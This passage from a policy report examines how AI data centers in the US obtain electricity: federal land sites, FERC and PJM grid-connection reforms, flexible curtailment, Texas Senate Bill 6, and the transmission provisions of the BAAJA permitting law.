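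Savannah River is a 310-square-mile complex that once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The department's nuclear security agency requested proposals in September 2025 and chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, in July 2026. *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company would lease the land in phases and build 2 GW of generation for a 1 GW data center. The spare capacity could supply the grid. In December 2026, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) still described the complex as a future site for data centers.

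Paducah has the most detailed plan. The Department of Energy requested offers in November 2025 and announced the companies it had chosen on 29 July 2026. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop the campus, and the power company NextEra Energy will build the gas plants and batteries and upgrade existing transmission lines. Private investors are to provide more than $100 billion, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

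The department expects Paducah's generation and storage to exceed the campus's needs and leave electricity for other customers. But if planners gave the gas plants the same 78% credit that PJM uses, 2 GW of gas would count as about 1.6 GW at peak demand, which is less than the campus's 1.8 GW. Batteries could cover the difference for some hours, but recharging them would require spare electricity.

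Redevelopment must also fit around the cleanup of the old plant. The department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The department plans to redevelop only parts of the site, so the campus doesn't have to wait for the whole cleanup.

### Power plants on military bases

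The Army has started with commercial power plants. In September 2026 it conditionally chose three developers to negotiate long-term leases for plants at six bases (Patel, 2026, *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*). Some of the proposed plants are nuclear.

These leases could help data centers by adding generation, but they don't provide sites to build them on. A developer that has been conditionally chosen must also still negotiate a lease, finance a plant and order equipment before it can produce any power.

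### Interior's first approval and the judge who froze it

The Interior Department controls far more land than the Energy Department. *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026) reports that a government survey found an area nearly the size of Montana that may suit data centers. Interior's Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the public land in the West, approved its first AI data center in June 2026.

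The developer, Townsite Solar 2, had wanted to build on city land in Boulder City, Nevada, but the city voted against the project. The company already held a 2023 right-of-way permit for a solar farm on nearby federal land. BLM amended that permit to allow an 80-acre data center with batteries and backup generators. BLM did so without a new environmental review or public comment period, according to *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026), an article from the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes the approach.

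In September an administrative judge at the Interior Department froze the approval, finding that BLM had probably acted unlawfully in treating a solar farm and a data center as much the same project. Weeks later BLM asked to have the approval set aside so it could reconsider the application. The project was still under legal and environmental scrutiny in December, according to FOX 13 News Utah's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026). BLM's attempt to speed up the project by skipping the review may have delayed it.

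It is unclear whether the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) can permit a data center through a right-of-way, and even a thorough review might not settle the question. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 lists the uses that qualify for a right-of-way, including pipelines, power lines and roads, but not data centers. BLM would probably have to rely on a general category for other facilities "in the public interest". Groetzinger argues that a privately owned data center doesn't fit that category and that BLM should use a lease under another part of the act, as it does for marinas and farms. No court has decided whether the category covers data centers, so a lender would be taking a risk on any campus built under a right-of-way. The Energy Department leases its land under other laws, so it doesn't face this problem.

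### Did federal land shorten the wait for power?

Federal land doesn't seem to have sped up data center construction so far. After listing 16 possible sites, the Energy Department took 15 months to choose its first developer for one of the four it selected. Private developers have taken the largest AI sites from empty land to operation in under two years. If Paducah had power available and Brookfield had started building there when it was chosen, a campus built at that speed could have opened by mid-2028.

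The department instead expects construction to end in 2031, four years after its original target for starting operations. Some of the extra time may reflect the size of the project, and the first buildings could open earlier. But the plan depends on new gas plants and transmission upgrades, as a large private campus would in a region without spare power. Paducah's old transmission lines can shorten the grid connection, but the project still needs new power plants.

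The competition for the site may even have delayed the power supply. The department chose NextEra through the same process as Brookfield, so NextEra could not be sure of the project until July 2026. If it waited until then to order equipment, the whole campus would have been ready sooner with a faster selection. The selection process may have caused little delay if NextEra had already secured turbines.

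Savannah River faces strong competition for power. Van Brimmer counted 12 data center projects in the river basin, including the federal one, with a combined demand of about 6.3 GW. Georgia Power is expanding a gas plant downstream but expects the first new turbine to start between 2029 and 2031. Generating power on site would make Amentum less dependent on the regional grid, but the company would still have to obtain its own turbines.

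Together, Paducah and Savannah River would supply 2.8 GW. That is less than 6% of the 50 GW that EPRI expects US AI data centers to need in 2030, and much of the two sites' supply may arrive after that year. Federal land has helped developers who couldn't find a site or win local support much more than it has helped those waiting for electricity.

### The attempt to ban data centers on public land

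On 30 September 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill to ban the development, sale or transfer of federal public land for new data centers and related infrastructure. He argued that data centers use up water and raise energy costs, and that public land belongs to taxpayers. His office cited reports that the administration was considering 12 data centers on more than 17,000 acres in six Western states (*Wyden Introduces Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*, 2026). By November, Bureau of Land Management records listed at least 17 proposed campuses and 13 related projects on more than 24,000 acres (Groetzinger, *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, 2026).

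Opponents also raised a possible conflict of interest. The news organization ProPublica had reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. Olalde reported that Burgum called his ethics "clean as a whistle" and said he had invested in software companies before they turned to AI.

Wyden tried to add his ban to BAAJA as an amendment. On 18 November the senators managing the debate left the amendment off their list of possible votes. Wyden and Oregon's other senator, Jeff Merkley, responded by blocking an agreement on the timetable, which delayed the bill. That day, 115 conservation, community and faith groups also called for an immediate halt to new commercial data centers on public land.

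The delay was short, and the Senate passed the bill the next day without amendments from rank-and-file members, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), and sent it to the House. The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged on 1 December, so the law the president signed two days later does not include the ban.

A ban on data centers on BLM land would probably have blocked little computing capacity in the near term, since the agency's only approval was already frozen. It would matter more for campuses still seeking approval, such as a 3,700-acre proposal near Twin Falls, Idaho. Democrats will have a stronger position in the next Congress and could try again, but they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

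## Changing the rules for connecting data centers to the grid

A data center on federal or private land needs a grid connection unless it generates all its own power. Since late 2025, federal regulators have pushed grid operators to speed up these connections. Faster studies could save about a year in PJM. A flexible connection could save more, because the site can start running before the utility finishes upgrading the grid.

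### From request to first power

The developer usually applies to the local utility, which owns the nearby lines and will sell the site its electricity.

| Step | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer states the location, the size and how fast demand will grow | The utility can't easily tell which requests are serious |
| Study | Engineers add the new load to a model of the grid and look for overloaded lines and unstable voltage | When another project changes or drops out, engineers may have to redo the work |
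| Contract | The developer commits to take service and often guarantees part of the upgrade cost | Negotiation and, in some cases, state approval |
| Upgrades | The utility builds or strengthens lines and substations | Permits, equipment and construction |
| First power | The utility switches the site on, and demand rises in stages | Full power may have to wait for the last upgrade |

In PJM, each utility studies local connections under its own procedures, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). PJM then checks that the utility's local upgrades won't harm the wider grid. Several data centers together can also require regional upgrades, which PJM plans itself. Buckeye, a power supplier in the region, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's part of the grid, which includes Northern Virginia, had led to roughly $12 billion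 of transmission investment across PJM.

In the worst cases, the study stage takes up less than half of the wait for a grid connection. PJM's current study timeline is two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). That is less than a third of the seven-year waits in Northern Virginia. Much of the rest goes to building the upgrades. A faster study lets that construction start sooner but doesn't shorten it.

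### Speculative and duplicate requests

Developers have good reason to apply in several places at once because applying is cheap and the wait is long. If a developer who wants one 500 MW campus asks five utilities for power, the utilities' forecasts will include 2.5 GW of demand, of which 2 GW will never exist. Some of the utilities may plan upgrades for that nonexistent demand, and a developer who is ready to build may have to wait behind one who isn't.

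PJM has no queue for data centers and other loads. It relies on utilities to report the large customers they expect, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains. Twelve utilities presented their figures in September 2026, and PJM began checking how likely the projects were to be built. The figures can change quickly. ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, recently told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had reported a year earlier.

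Forecasts can fall just as fast. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW of generating capacity to cover a shortfall. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026), in the trade publication Utility Dive. A shortfall is the difference between demand and supply, which are both much larger, so a modest drop in forecast demand can remove most of it.

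The usual remedy is to make applicants pay earlier. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, charges a $10,000 application fee and requires a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if the site needs more detailed electrical modeling. For a campus that costs billions of dollars, these sums will deter only the least serious applicants. Requiring developers to prove that they control the land, or to guarantee that they will pay for grid upgrades, should deter more applicants.

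### What FERC and the states each control

Connecting a data center to the grid involves both state and federal regulators. States regulate the utility's retail sale of electricity to the data center, and FERC regulates the interstate transmission system that the utility uses to deliver it.

| FERC | States |
|---|---|
| Rates and terms of interstate transmission | Rates and terms of retail sales |
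| Wholesale power sales between states | Which companies may sell to retail customers |
| How grid operators study the transmission service a large load needs | Where developers may build data centers, power plants and lines |

In its June 2026 order to PJM, FERC concluded that it has exclusive authority over how operators study transmission service for large loads. Its reason was that these studies determine which upgrades the grid needs, and the cost of those upgrades enters transmission rates. FERC did not decide how far its authority extends over other parts of the connection.

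This division slows reform because no single regulator can change the whole process. FERC can order a faster study, but a state can still refuse the site. Even after a state approves the site and the retail contract, the project may wait for a transmission study that the state doesn't control. The problem hardly arises in most of Texas, because the state's main grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

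### The October 2025 directive and the June 2026 orders

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large loads and asked it to act by the end of April 2026. His draft would have covered loads above 20 MW. According to the National Law Review, it called for operators to study loads and power plants together, and for standard deposits, proof of readiness and penalties for withdrawing.

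On 18 June 2026 FERC issued a separate order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates, rather than writing a national rule: PJM, SPP and the operators for the Midwest, California, New York and New England. According to the law firm Linklaters, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said separate orders would be quicker than a rulemaking. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders did not go as far as the administration wanted.

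Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can replace an operator's connection rules if it finds them unjust or unreasonable. In June it reached only a preliminary view that the rules appeared to fail that test, so its orders did not change them. FERC gave the operators and their utilities 60 days to defend their rules or say how they would fix them, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

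FERC's summary lists five areas for reform:

- clear applications and efficient studies;
- protection against shifting upgrade costs to other transmission customers;
- rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant;
- new services for loads that can reduce their demand;
- joint studies for power plants and the large loads near them.

In its order to PJM, FERC described a timely study as one that takes 60 to 90 days. It suggested treating a new customer as a large load if the customer needs at least 50 megawatts and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. It also wanted operators to consider equipment that increases the capacity of existing lines, which could make some upgrades unnecessary.

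The orders do not cover utilities outside the six regions, including most of those in the Southeast. FERC kept the national proceeding open for possible action there, according to the law firm White & Case.

### PJM's first plan and why FERC rejected most of it

PJM also had too few power plants, a problem that faster studies could not solve. It expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers. Its capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in future years, had secured less capacity than its reliability requirement for both 2027/28 and 2028/29.

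Participants produced 12 rival proposals in 2025, but none won a supermajority, according to *Planning*, part of PJM's annual report. PJM's independent market monitor wanted a queue that would keep large loads off the grid until there was enough generation and transmission for them. It also filed a complaint with FERC over PJM's authority to turn large loads away, but FERC denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider.

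PJM chose to let data centers connect first and to cut their power when supplies ran short. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) would have applied this to new loads of at least 50 MW that entered service after 1 June 2027 without bringing enough new generating capacity of their own. In an emergency, utilities would have had to cut these loads within 10 minutes, before PJM called on its existing emergency programs. A site could have kept running on backup generators where its permits allowed, and would have received a payment for leaving the grid.

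PJM would have limited the total it could cut each year:

maximum cut = the smaller of (the region's capacity shortage, new large load without its own capacity).

With a 4 GW shortfall and 6 GW of load that it was allowed to cut, PJM could have cut up to 4 GW of that load, though in most hours it would have cut none.

FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan on 9 October 2026. It said the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In a shortage, the plan would have cut power to a new data center before an otherwise identical one that opened a year earlier. The ruling left decisions about cutting power to data centers in a shortage largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). PJM covers all or part of 13 states, so a developer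 could face different rules in different states.

### PJM's proposal for a one-year study

On 16 November 2026, PJM filed a proposal called Fast Energization to cut the study timeline from two years to one. PJM would study new power plants and the transmission service for large loads in a single process. Today it studies them separately, so it can plan an upgrade for a data center without accounting for a power plant that would make the upgrade smaller.

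The process would start with quick rounds of screening to give applicants an early idea of their prospects. To continue, applicants would then have to put up money and prove they were ready to build. PJM expects this to remove speculative projects before the detailed study and so reduce rework. States would also see which upgrades each data center requires, so that they can decide who pays.

A year is still much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large power customers, argued that the combined process, which he called a "mega queue", would slow both new generation and new customer connections (Miller, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). Data centers that a utility can now study on its own could lose time if they had to wait for a regional round. Projects that currently need two separate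 studies have more to gain.

PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by 16 March 2027. Even if FERC approves the proposal by then, a study that started immediately would end in the spring of 2028. The developer would have less than three years to finish any upgrades by the end of 2030.

The other regional operators' plans focus on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes five operators' filings as sweeping. All these plans still need FERC's approval.

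### How a flexible connection brings power sooner

Utilities build grids for the hours of highest demand, which usually come during heat waves and cold snaps. For most of the year, the same lines and power plants have spare capacity. If a data center agrees to use less power during peak hours, the utility can connect it before finishing the upgrades needed to meet peak demand.

A data center can reduce its demand on the grid by pausing some work, moving it to another region, drawing on batteries or running backup generators. Each option gives the grid the same relief, and all but the first let the computing continue.

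In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create three services for data centers that share a connection with a power plant. In June 2026 it set some of their main terms and ordered PJM to revise others, according to the Troutman Energy Report. FERC also told the regional grid operators to consider similar services for flexible data centers without a power plant on site.

- Interim service is non-firm until the utility finishes the upgrades, and then becomes firm. It saves the most time for a developer who ultimately wants normal service. The law firm behind Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* expects it to give data centers faster access to the grid.
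- Non-firm contract service stays non-firm permanently. The data center gets power only when the transmission system has room and there is no emergency. It pays no charge for generation capacity, because PJM doesn't have to plan for its demand, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.
- Firm contract service guarantees part of the load. A 1 GW campus with 600 MW of its own generation could reserve 400 MW from the grid and install controls that stop it from taking more.

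SPP has gone further with a conditional service for large loads that does not require a power plant at the site. FERC accepted it on 5 June 2026. SPP delivers power when it is available and can interrupt the supply. A customer can use the service for up to seven years while it arranges enough generation, waits for grid upgrades, or both. The time limit gives the customer a reason to secure firm service, but it also puts the developer at risk, because a delay to the upgrades could leave a finished campus without guaranteed power when the seven years run out.

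Flexible service can save more time than a faster study. In a hypothetical project, the upgrades take 36 months after the study, but the utility can build a basic connection in 12.

| Approach | Study | Construction before first power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year study, firm service | 24 months | 36 months | 60 months |
| One-year study, firm service | 12 months | 36 months | 48 months |
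| One-year study, interim service | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The faster study saves one year, and interim service saves another two. The site still needs its own substation and a line to the grid, so flexible service saves little time where building them is the slow part. It also doesn't help when no power plant is available to generate the electricity the site needs.

### What a 0.5% cut means for a 1 GW site

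A 1 GW data center that ran at full power all year would use

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

A curtailment rate of 0.5% means the site gives up 0.5% of that energy:

0.005 × 8,760 GWh = 43.8 GWh.

That equals 43.8 hours of complete shutdown. If the site cuts only half its load each time, the cuts total 87.6 hours, and if it cuts a quarter, they total about 175 hours.

Suppose the site connects two years sooner by accepting these cuts. It gains about 17,430 GWh over those two years. At 43.8 GWh a year, the cuts would take about 400 years to add up to the same amount. A developer short of power should therefore accept them if it can count on a rate near 0.5%. But non-firm service may not limit the number of hours cut, and a badly overloaded local line could lead to far more cuts.

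### Duke University's estimate of spare room on the grid

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University, contains the best-known estimate of how much flexible load the existing grid could take. The estimate is based on hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas, which together cover about 95% of US peak demand.

For each area, they added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the area's past summer or winter peak, they cut the new load by the excess. They then increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it could have used:

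curtailment rate = energy cut ÷ energy the new load would use without cuts.

| Curtailment rate | New load the grid could take | Average hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

At 0.5%, the average cut lasted about two hours. A 1 GW site that lost 43.8 GWh over 177 hours would lose about 250 MW at a time, so it would typically keep three quarters of its power during a cut.

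The national total of 98 GW is well above the 50 GW that EPRI expects US AI data centers to need in 2030. But the spare capacity isn't always where developers want to build. Norris and colleagues found about 18 GW in PJM at the 0.5% rate, which is 60% of the data center growth PJM expected by 2030.

The estimate has several weaknesses, and most of them make it too high.

- It leaves out transmission limits within each area. A region can have plenty of spare generation while the substation next to the data center is full.
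- It assumes that the generation available at past peaks is available all season. Plants often close for maintenance in spring and autumn, and some have since retired.
- Other customers will use the same room. New factories, electric cars and data centers with firm contracts all reduce what is left.
- It uses average rates over several years. In a year with a long heat wave, a site could face many more hours of cuts, often on consecutive days.

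Norris and colleagues presented their figures as a first estimate of the potential, not as a plan for connecting 98 GW. Their estimate does show that a shortage at peak hours is different from a shortage all year. A utility still has to study each site before it can promise a connection.

### Texas's curtailment law

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires some large electricity users to draw less from the grid when power is short. It applies mainly to new loads of at least 75 MW on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Large loads that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT orders blackouts in an emergency. Before ordering blackouts, ERCOT can also tell sites with enough backup generation to switch to it or use less power. A separate voluntary program pays large customers to reduce demand when ERCOT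 expects a shortage.

The law also targets speculative requests. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. The disclosure rule directly addresses duplicate requests, but only those within the state.

PJM's plan failed partly because it intruded on state authority. Texas regulates both its main grid and its utilities, so it could impose similar cuts without that conflict. But the law doesn't guarantee that data centers will get power sooner in return. How soon they get it depends more on a separate change that the state's utility commission approved in June 2026. ERCOT will study eligible large loads in groups instead of one at a time, so a change to one project should no longer force a series of new studies. Linklaters reported that the first group was due to start that summer and that ERCOT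 expected to take applications for the next in summer 2027.

In early December 2026 the main changes stood as follows.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| SPP's study process for large loads | FERC accepted it in January 2026 |
| SPP's non-firm service | FERC accepted it in June 2026 |
| PJM's services for data centers beside power plants | FERC ordered them and set key terms; PJM had to revise some rules |
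| PJM's plan to cut new large loads first | FERC rejected most of it |
| PJM's one-year joint study | Proposed |
| Other regional operators' November plans | Proposed |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Law |
| National rule for connecting large loads | None |

### Can AI operators accept interruptions?

Training runs can stop and restart because developers regularly save their progress. A pause loses only the work done since the last save, but it leaves expensive chips idle. Inference is harder to interrupt because users are waiting for answers. A company with several data centers can send some requests to other sites if they have spare capacity.

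A small test in Phoenix suggests that software can reduce a data center's power use without stopping all its jobs. Colangelo and colleagues, in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while keeping the most important jobs within their performance limits. The average cut in the Duke study was about as deep. But frontier clusters are far larger, and a large training run leaves operators less choice about which jobs to slow down.

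Some companies have agreed to such cuts. In August 2025 Google announced agreements with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce AI work when the grid is under strain. Cost is probably a smaller obstacle to wider use than the lack of a fixed limit on cuts, which makes it harder for developers to promise reliable service to customers and lenders. If a 1 GW campus cost its owner $10 billion a year, leaving 0.5% of it idle would waste about $50 million, far less than the cost of leaving chips without power for a year.

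Backup generators can keep the computers running, but air permits often restrict how long diesel units may operate. How quickly a site switches to backup power also affects the grid. SPP generally limits large loads to changes of 20 MW a minute, so a 1 GW site would take 50 minutes to shut down completely unless SPP told it to move faster.

On 22 July 2026, data centers in PJM using nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators almost immediately after a routine grid disturbance, without warning or being asked to. It was the largest such switch in PJM's history, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), and it affected voltage and frequency across the eastern United States. In November, PJM proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through such disturbances.

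## Planning, approving and paying for long-distance power lines

Faster connections help only if the region has enough electricity to deliver, and PJM expects to run short. A neighboring region may have power to spare at the same hour, and a long-distance line could bring it in. BAAJA is meant to get more of these lines built, but a line that goes through its new planning process probably won't carry power until the mid-2030s. Upgrades to existing lines can add capacity much sooner.

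### Why one region runs short while another has a surplus

Each region needs enough generation for its own worst hour, and those hours often fall at different times. A heat wave may drive up demand in Virginia while the Midwest stays mild and its wind farms produce more than local customers use. The amount one region can import at such a time is

imports = min(shortage, neighbor's surplus, spare capacity of the lines between them).

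Suppose a region is 4 GW short of power, its neighbor has 8 GW to spare, and the lines between them can carry only another 1 GW. A new 3 GW line would cover the remaining 3 GW without new power plants, but it wouldn't help if a winter storm left both regions short at once.

In November 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, sent FERC a study of these links. The study found a need for about 35 GW more transfer capability between regions, according to Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2026), a coalition that campaigns for more lines.

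The United States has been building long-distance power lines far too slowly. Hayes and Skucas (2026) cite a count of fewer than 60 miles of new high-capacity line in 2023. A more recent figure from Americans for a Clean Energy Grid is 888 miles, which is less than the length of two lines from New Mexico to Arizona.

### The three obstacles to a line between regions

Grid operators plan mainly for their own regions, so a line connecting two regions may be in neither region's plan. A 2024 study by NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, lists a lack of motivation to plan such lines as one of the main challenges.

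A developer then needs approval from every state on the route. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* explains that one state can block a line that all its neighbors want. Defenders of this arrangement say it lets each state protect its own residents. A state in the middle of the route may have good reason to refuse, because the towers stand on its land but the power goes elsewhere.

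The states and utilities must also agree on who pays. Suppose a line costs $3 billion and brings three states $4 billion in benefits.

| State | Benefit | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.4 billion | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| B | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| C | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | $0.3 billion |

If the states split the cost equally, state C loses $600 million and will probably refuse to approve the route. Charging each state in proportion to its benefit leaves every state better off, but gives each one a reason to claim that its benefit is small. Such claims are hard to disprove because estimates of benefits depend on decades of future fuel prices and demand.

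### One completed line took about 18 years

SunZia is a 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, and the power can continue from there to California. Senator Heinrich of New Mexico used the line as his main example when he presented BAAJA, according to Heatmap News' *Why Everyone Loves BAAJA's Transmission Section* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
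| First federal review | 2008 to January 2015 | 6 to 7 years |
| State reviews, a change of route and a second federal review | January 2015 to May 2023 | 8 years |
| Final preparation and construction | May 2023 to 2026 | 3 years |

New Mexico's regulators rejected SunZia's application in 2018. The developers later moved part of the route away from a missile range, which required the second federal review. About 15 of the 18 years passed before construction began. SunZia avoided the argument over cost sharing because its developer financed the line and planned to recover the money by selling wind power. A line that customers in several states have to pay for could take even longer.

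### How BAAJA handles planning and cost sharing

The substitute that became law kept the September bill's sections on transmission permits, planning, local lines, competition and advanced technologies, though some details may have changed.

The September bill required neighboring regions to agree on common planning methods and plan lines together, according to *Monopoly utilities are likely to try to kill transmission reform* (Pomerantz and Tait, 2026). The requirement builds on FERC's Order 1920 of May 2024, which made utilities plan for long-term needs within each region. Joint planning produces an official forecast of the benefits of a line between regions. Developers can use that forecast to argue for approval and to divide the cost.

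BAAJA also set federal standards for dividing costs, which each region had previously divided by its own method. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called cost sharing "by far probably the most important part of this bill" in DiGangi (2026), *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*. His case is strong because a developer with an approved route still can't build if nobody has agreed to pay.

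The bill also barred federal rules that give the local utility the first right to build a line between regions, so that other companies could compete for it. It let state regulators refer a utility's local line spending to a joint federal and state team. If the team found that the utility had ignored cheaper options or obstructed regional planning, FERC could cut the utility's profit on those local lines and fine it up to $5 million per project.

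### When FERC can approve a route

In 2005, Congress first gave FERC limited authority to approve interstate lines, but court rulings left that authority almost unusable. FERC also could not act until the Energy Department had designated the area as one where new lines served the national interest.

BAAJA removes the need for the department's advance approval. FERC can permit a line it considers "necessary in the national interest", and the permit can also settle how to divide the cost, according to *Congress notched the permitting reform win* (Camacho and Tamborrino, 2026). A developer can turn to FERC if a state has rejected the line or has taken more than a year to decide. FERC can process the application while the state is still reviewing it, according to *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural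 Resources). If the reviews overlap, the developer doesn't lose the whole year waiting for the state.

This power may have most of its effect even if FERC never uses it. Matthew Christiansen, formerly FERC's general counsel, told Camacho and Tamborrino that existing utilities will build more ambitious lines to keep out rivals that could get a federal permit. State regulators also have a reason to negotiate over a route if FERC may otherwise approve one they like less.

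### Congestion studies and public finance

A transmission line is congested when it is full and customers beyond it must buy more expensive local power. The September bill required the Energy Department to study congestion and allowed the department to designate regions for public financing, according to *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* (Lala, 2026).

The department already does similar studies. It published a draft of its *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) in July under an older law, so another study may change little by itself. Public financing could help a line whose benefits arrive too slowly for private investors, but the department can choose not to offer it.

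### Supporters and opponents of the transmission title

Several critics of BAAJA's environmental provisions liked its transmission title. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Sierra Club both supported it while fighting the bill, and John Podesta, who had advised President Biden on climate, called its reforms "pretty strong". *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that NRDC's modeling found "real but modest" climate benefits. NRDC's president, Manish Bapna, warned that new lines would worsen climate change if they carried power from fossil fuels. Data center developers don't share this concern, because a line relieves a power shortage whatever fuel the plant burns.

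States were more divided over the title's effect on their authority. S&P Global reported that former regulators, utility executives and grid experts at a House hearing in May 2026 generally favored federal guidelines for planning and cost sharing but disagreed about federal power over routes. Some Republicans in Congress wanted to give states more control. Their FAIR Act, which Americans for a Clean Energy Grid listed among pending bills in October, would forbid charging a state's customers for a line that the state's officials had not expressly approved. State C could then refuse to pay anything and still benefit from the line.

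Maryland's dispute with PJM shows why states want that protection. The state's ratepayer advocate complained to FERC that PJM was making Maryland customers pay for lines that serve data centers but don't benefit those customers, and state lawmakers backed the complaint (Howland, 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*).

Utilities object to long-distance lines mainly because the lines bring in cheaper electricity, which can reduce the income of the utilities' own power plants. Pomerantz and Tait, longtime critics of the industry, cite an estimate by the economist Catherine Hausman that a better-connected grid would have cut the net revenues of two subsidiaries of Entergy, a utility company in the South, by $850 million in 2022. Utilities have built many local lines, which don't bring in this competition. Pomerantz and Tait expected the strongest lobbying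 from the Southeast, where most utilities don't belong to a regional grid operator.

NRECA and APPA, the national associations for electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities, endorsed BAAJA. In a letter to the sponsors, they said their support depended on a change that spared their members burdensome new FERC regulation.

### What FERC must still write, and by when

Much of the title has no practical effect until FERC turns it into rules. Congress ordered at least eight, and Camacho and Tamborrino give deadlines for four of them. Counted from the signing on 3 December 2026, they fall on these dates:

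| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Who pays the energy costs of data centers | proposal in early March 2027, final rule a year later |
| Technologies that get more out of existing lines | early December 2027 |
| Automated studies for connecting power plants | early December 2027 |
| How states refer utilities for federal enforcement | early December 2027 |

FERC must also extend Order 1920 to planning between regions, which may be slow, judging by the original order. FERC began work on that order in July 2021, according to Advanced Energy United's *FERC's Transmission Planning and Cost Allocation Reforms*, and took almost three years to finish it. Regional operators were still working to comply in February 2026, according to Advanced Energy United's *The Transmission Possible Newsletter* (2026).

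FERC now has to write several major rules at once, after losing more than 10% of its staff in 2025. Commissioner Lindsay See said that carrying out BAAJA "is our 2027 agenda". During the same months, the commission also has to handle the regional operators' plans for connecting data centers.

### When a new line could carry power

The following timeline for a new line between regions is illustrative and assumes that FERC works much faster than it did on Order 1920.

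| Step | Assumed time | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| FERC writes the planning rule | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Regions submit joint planning procedures | 1 year | December 2028 |
| Regions agree on their first joint plan | 1 year | December 2029 |
| Developer gets the route approved | 2 years | December 2031 |
| Construction | 3 years | December 2034 |

The second step matches the 12 months that Order 1920 allowed, from the date it took effect, for filings on coordination between regions (Troutman, 2024). The approval step assumes that the federal environmental study meets its two-year limit and that state and federal reviews overlap. If FERC took as long on the planning rule as it did on Order 1920, the line would open in late 2036.

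A developer who already has a route and a way to pay for the line can skip the first three steps. If the reviews had started on the day the president signed BAAJA, they would end in December 2028. Construction would then take three years, until December 2031. A shorter line that takes two years to build could open just before the end of 2030.

The new lines most likely to carry power before 2030 are therefore those that already have most of their permits or are under construction. BAAJA can help these projects keep their approvals and get through lawsuits, but its new planning process comes too late for them.

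### Faster upgrades to existing lines

A utility can often send more power through a corridor without building a new line. Current heats a wire, making it expand and sag toward the ground, so engineers limit how much current it may carry.

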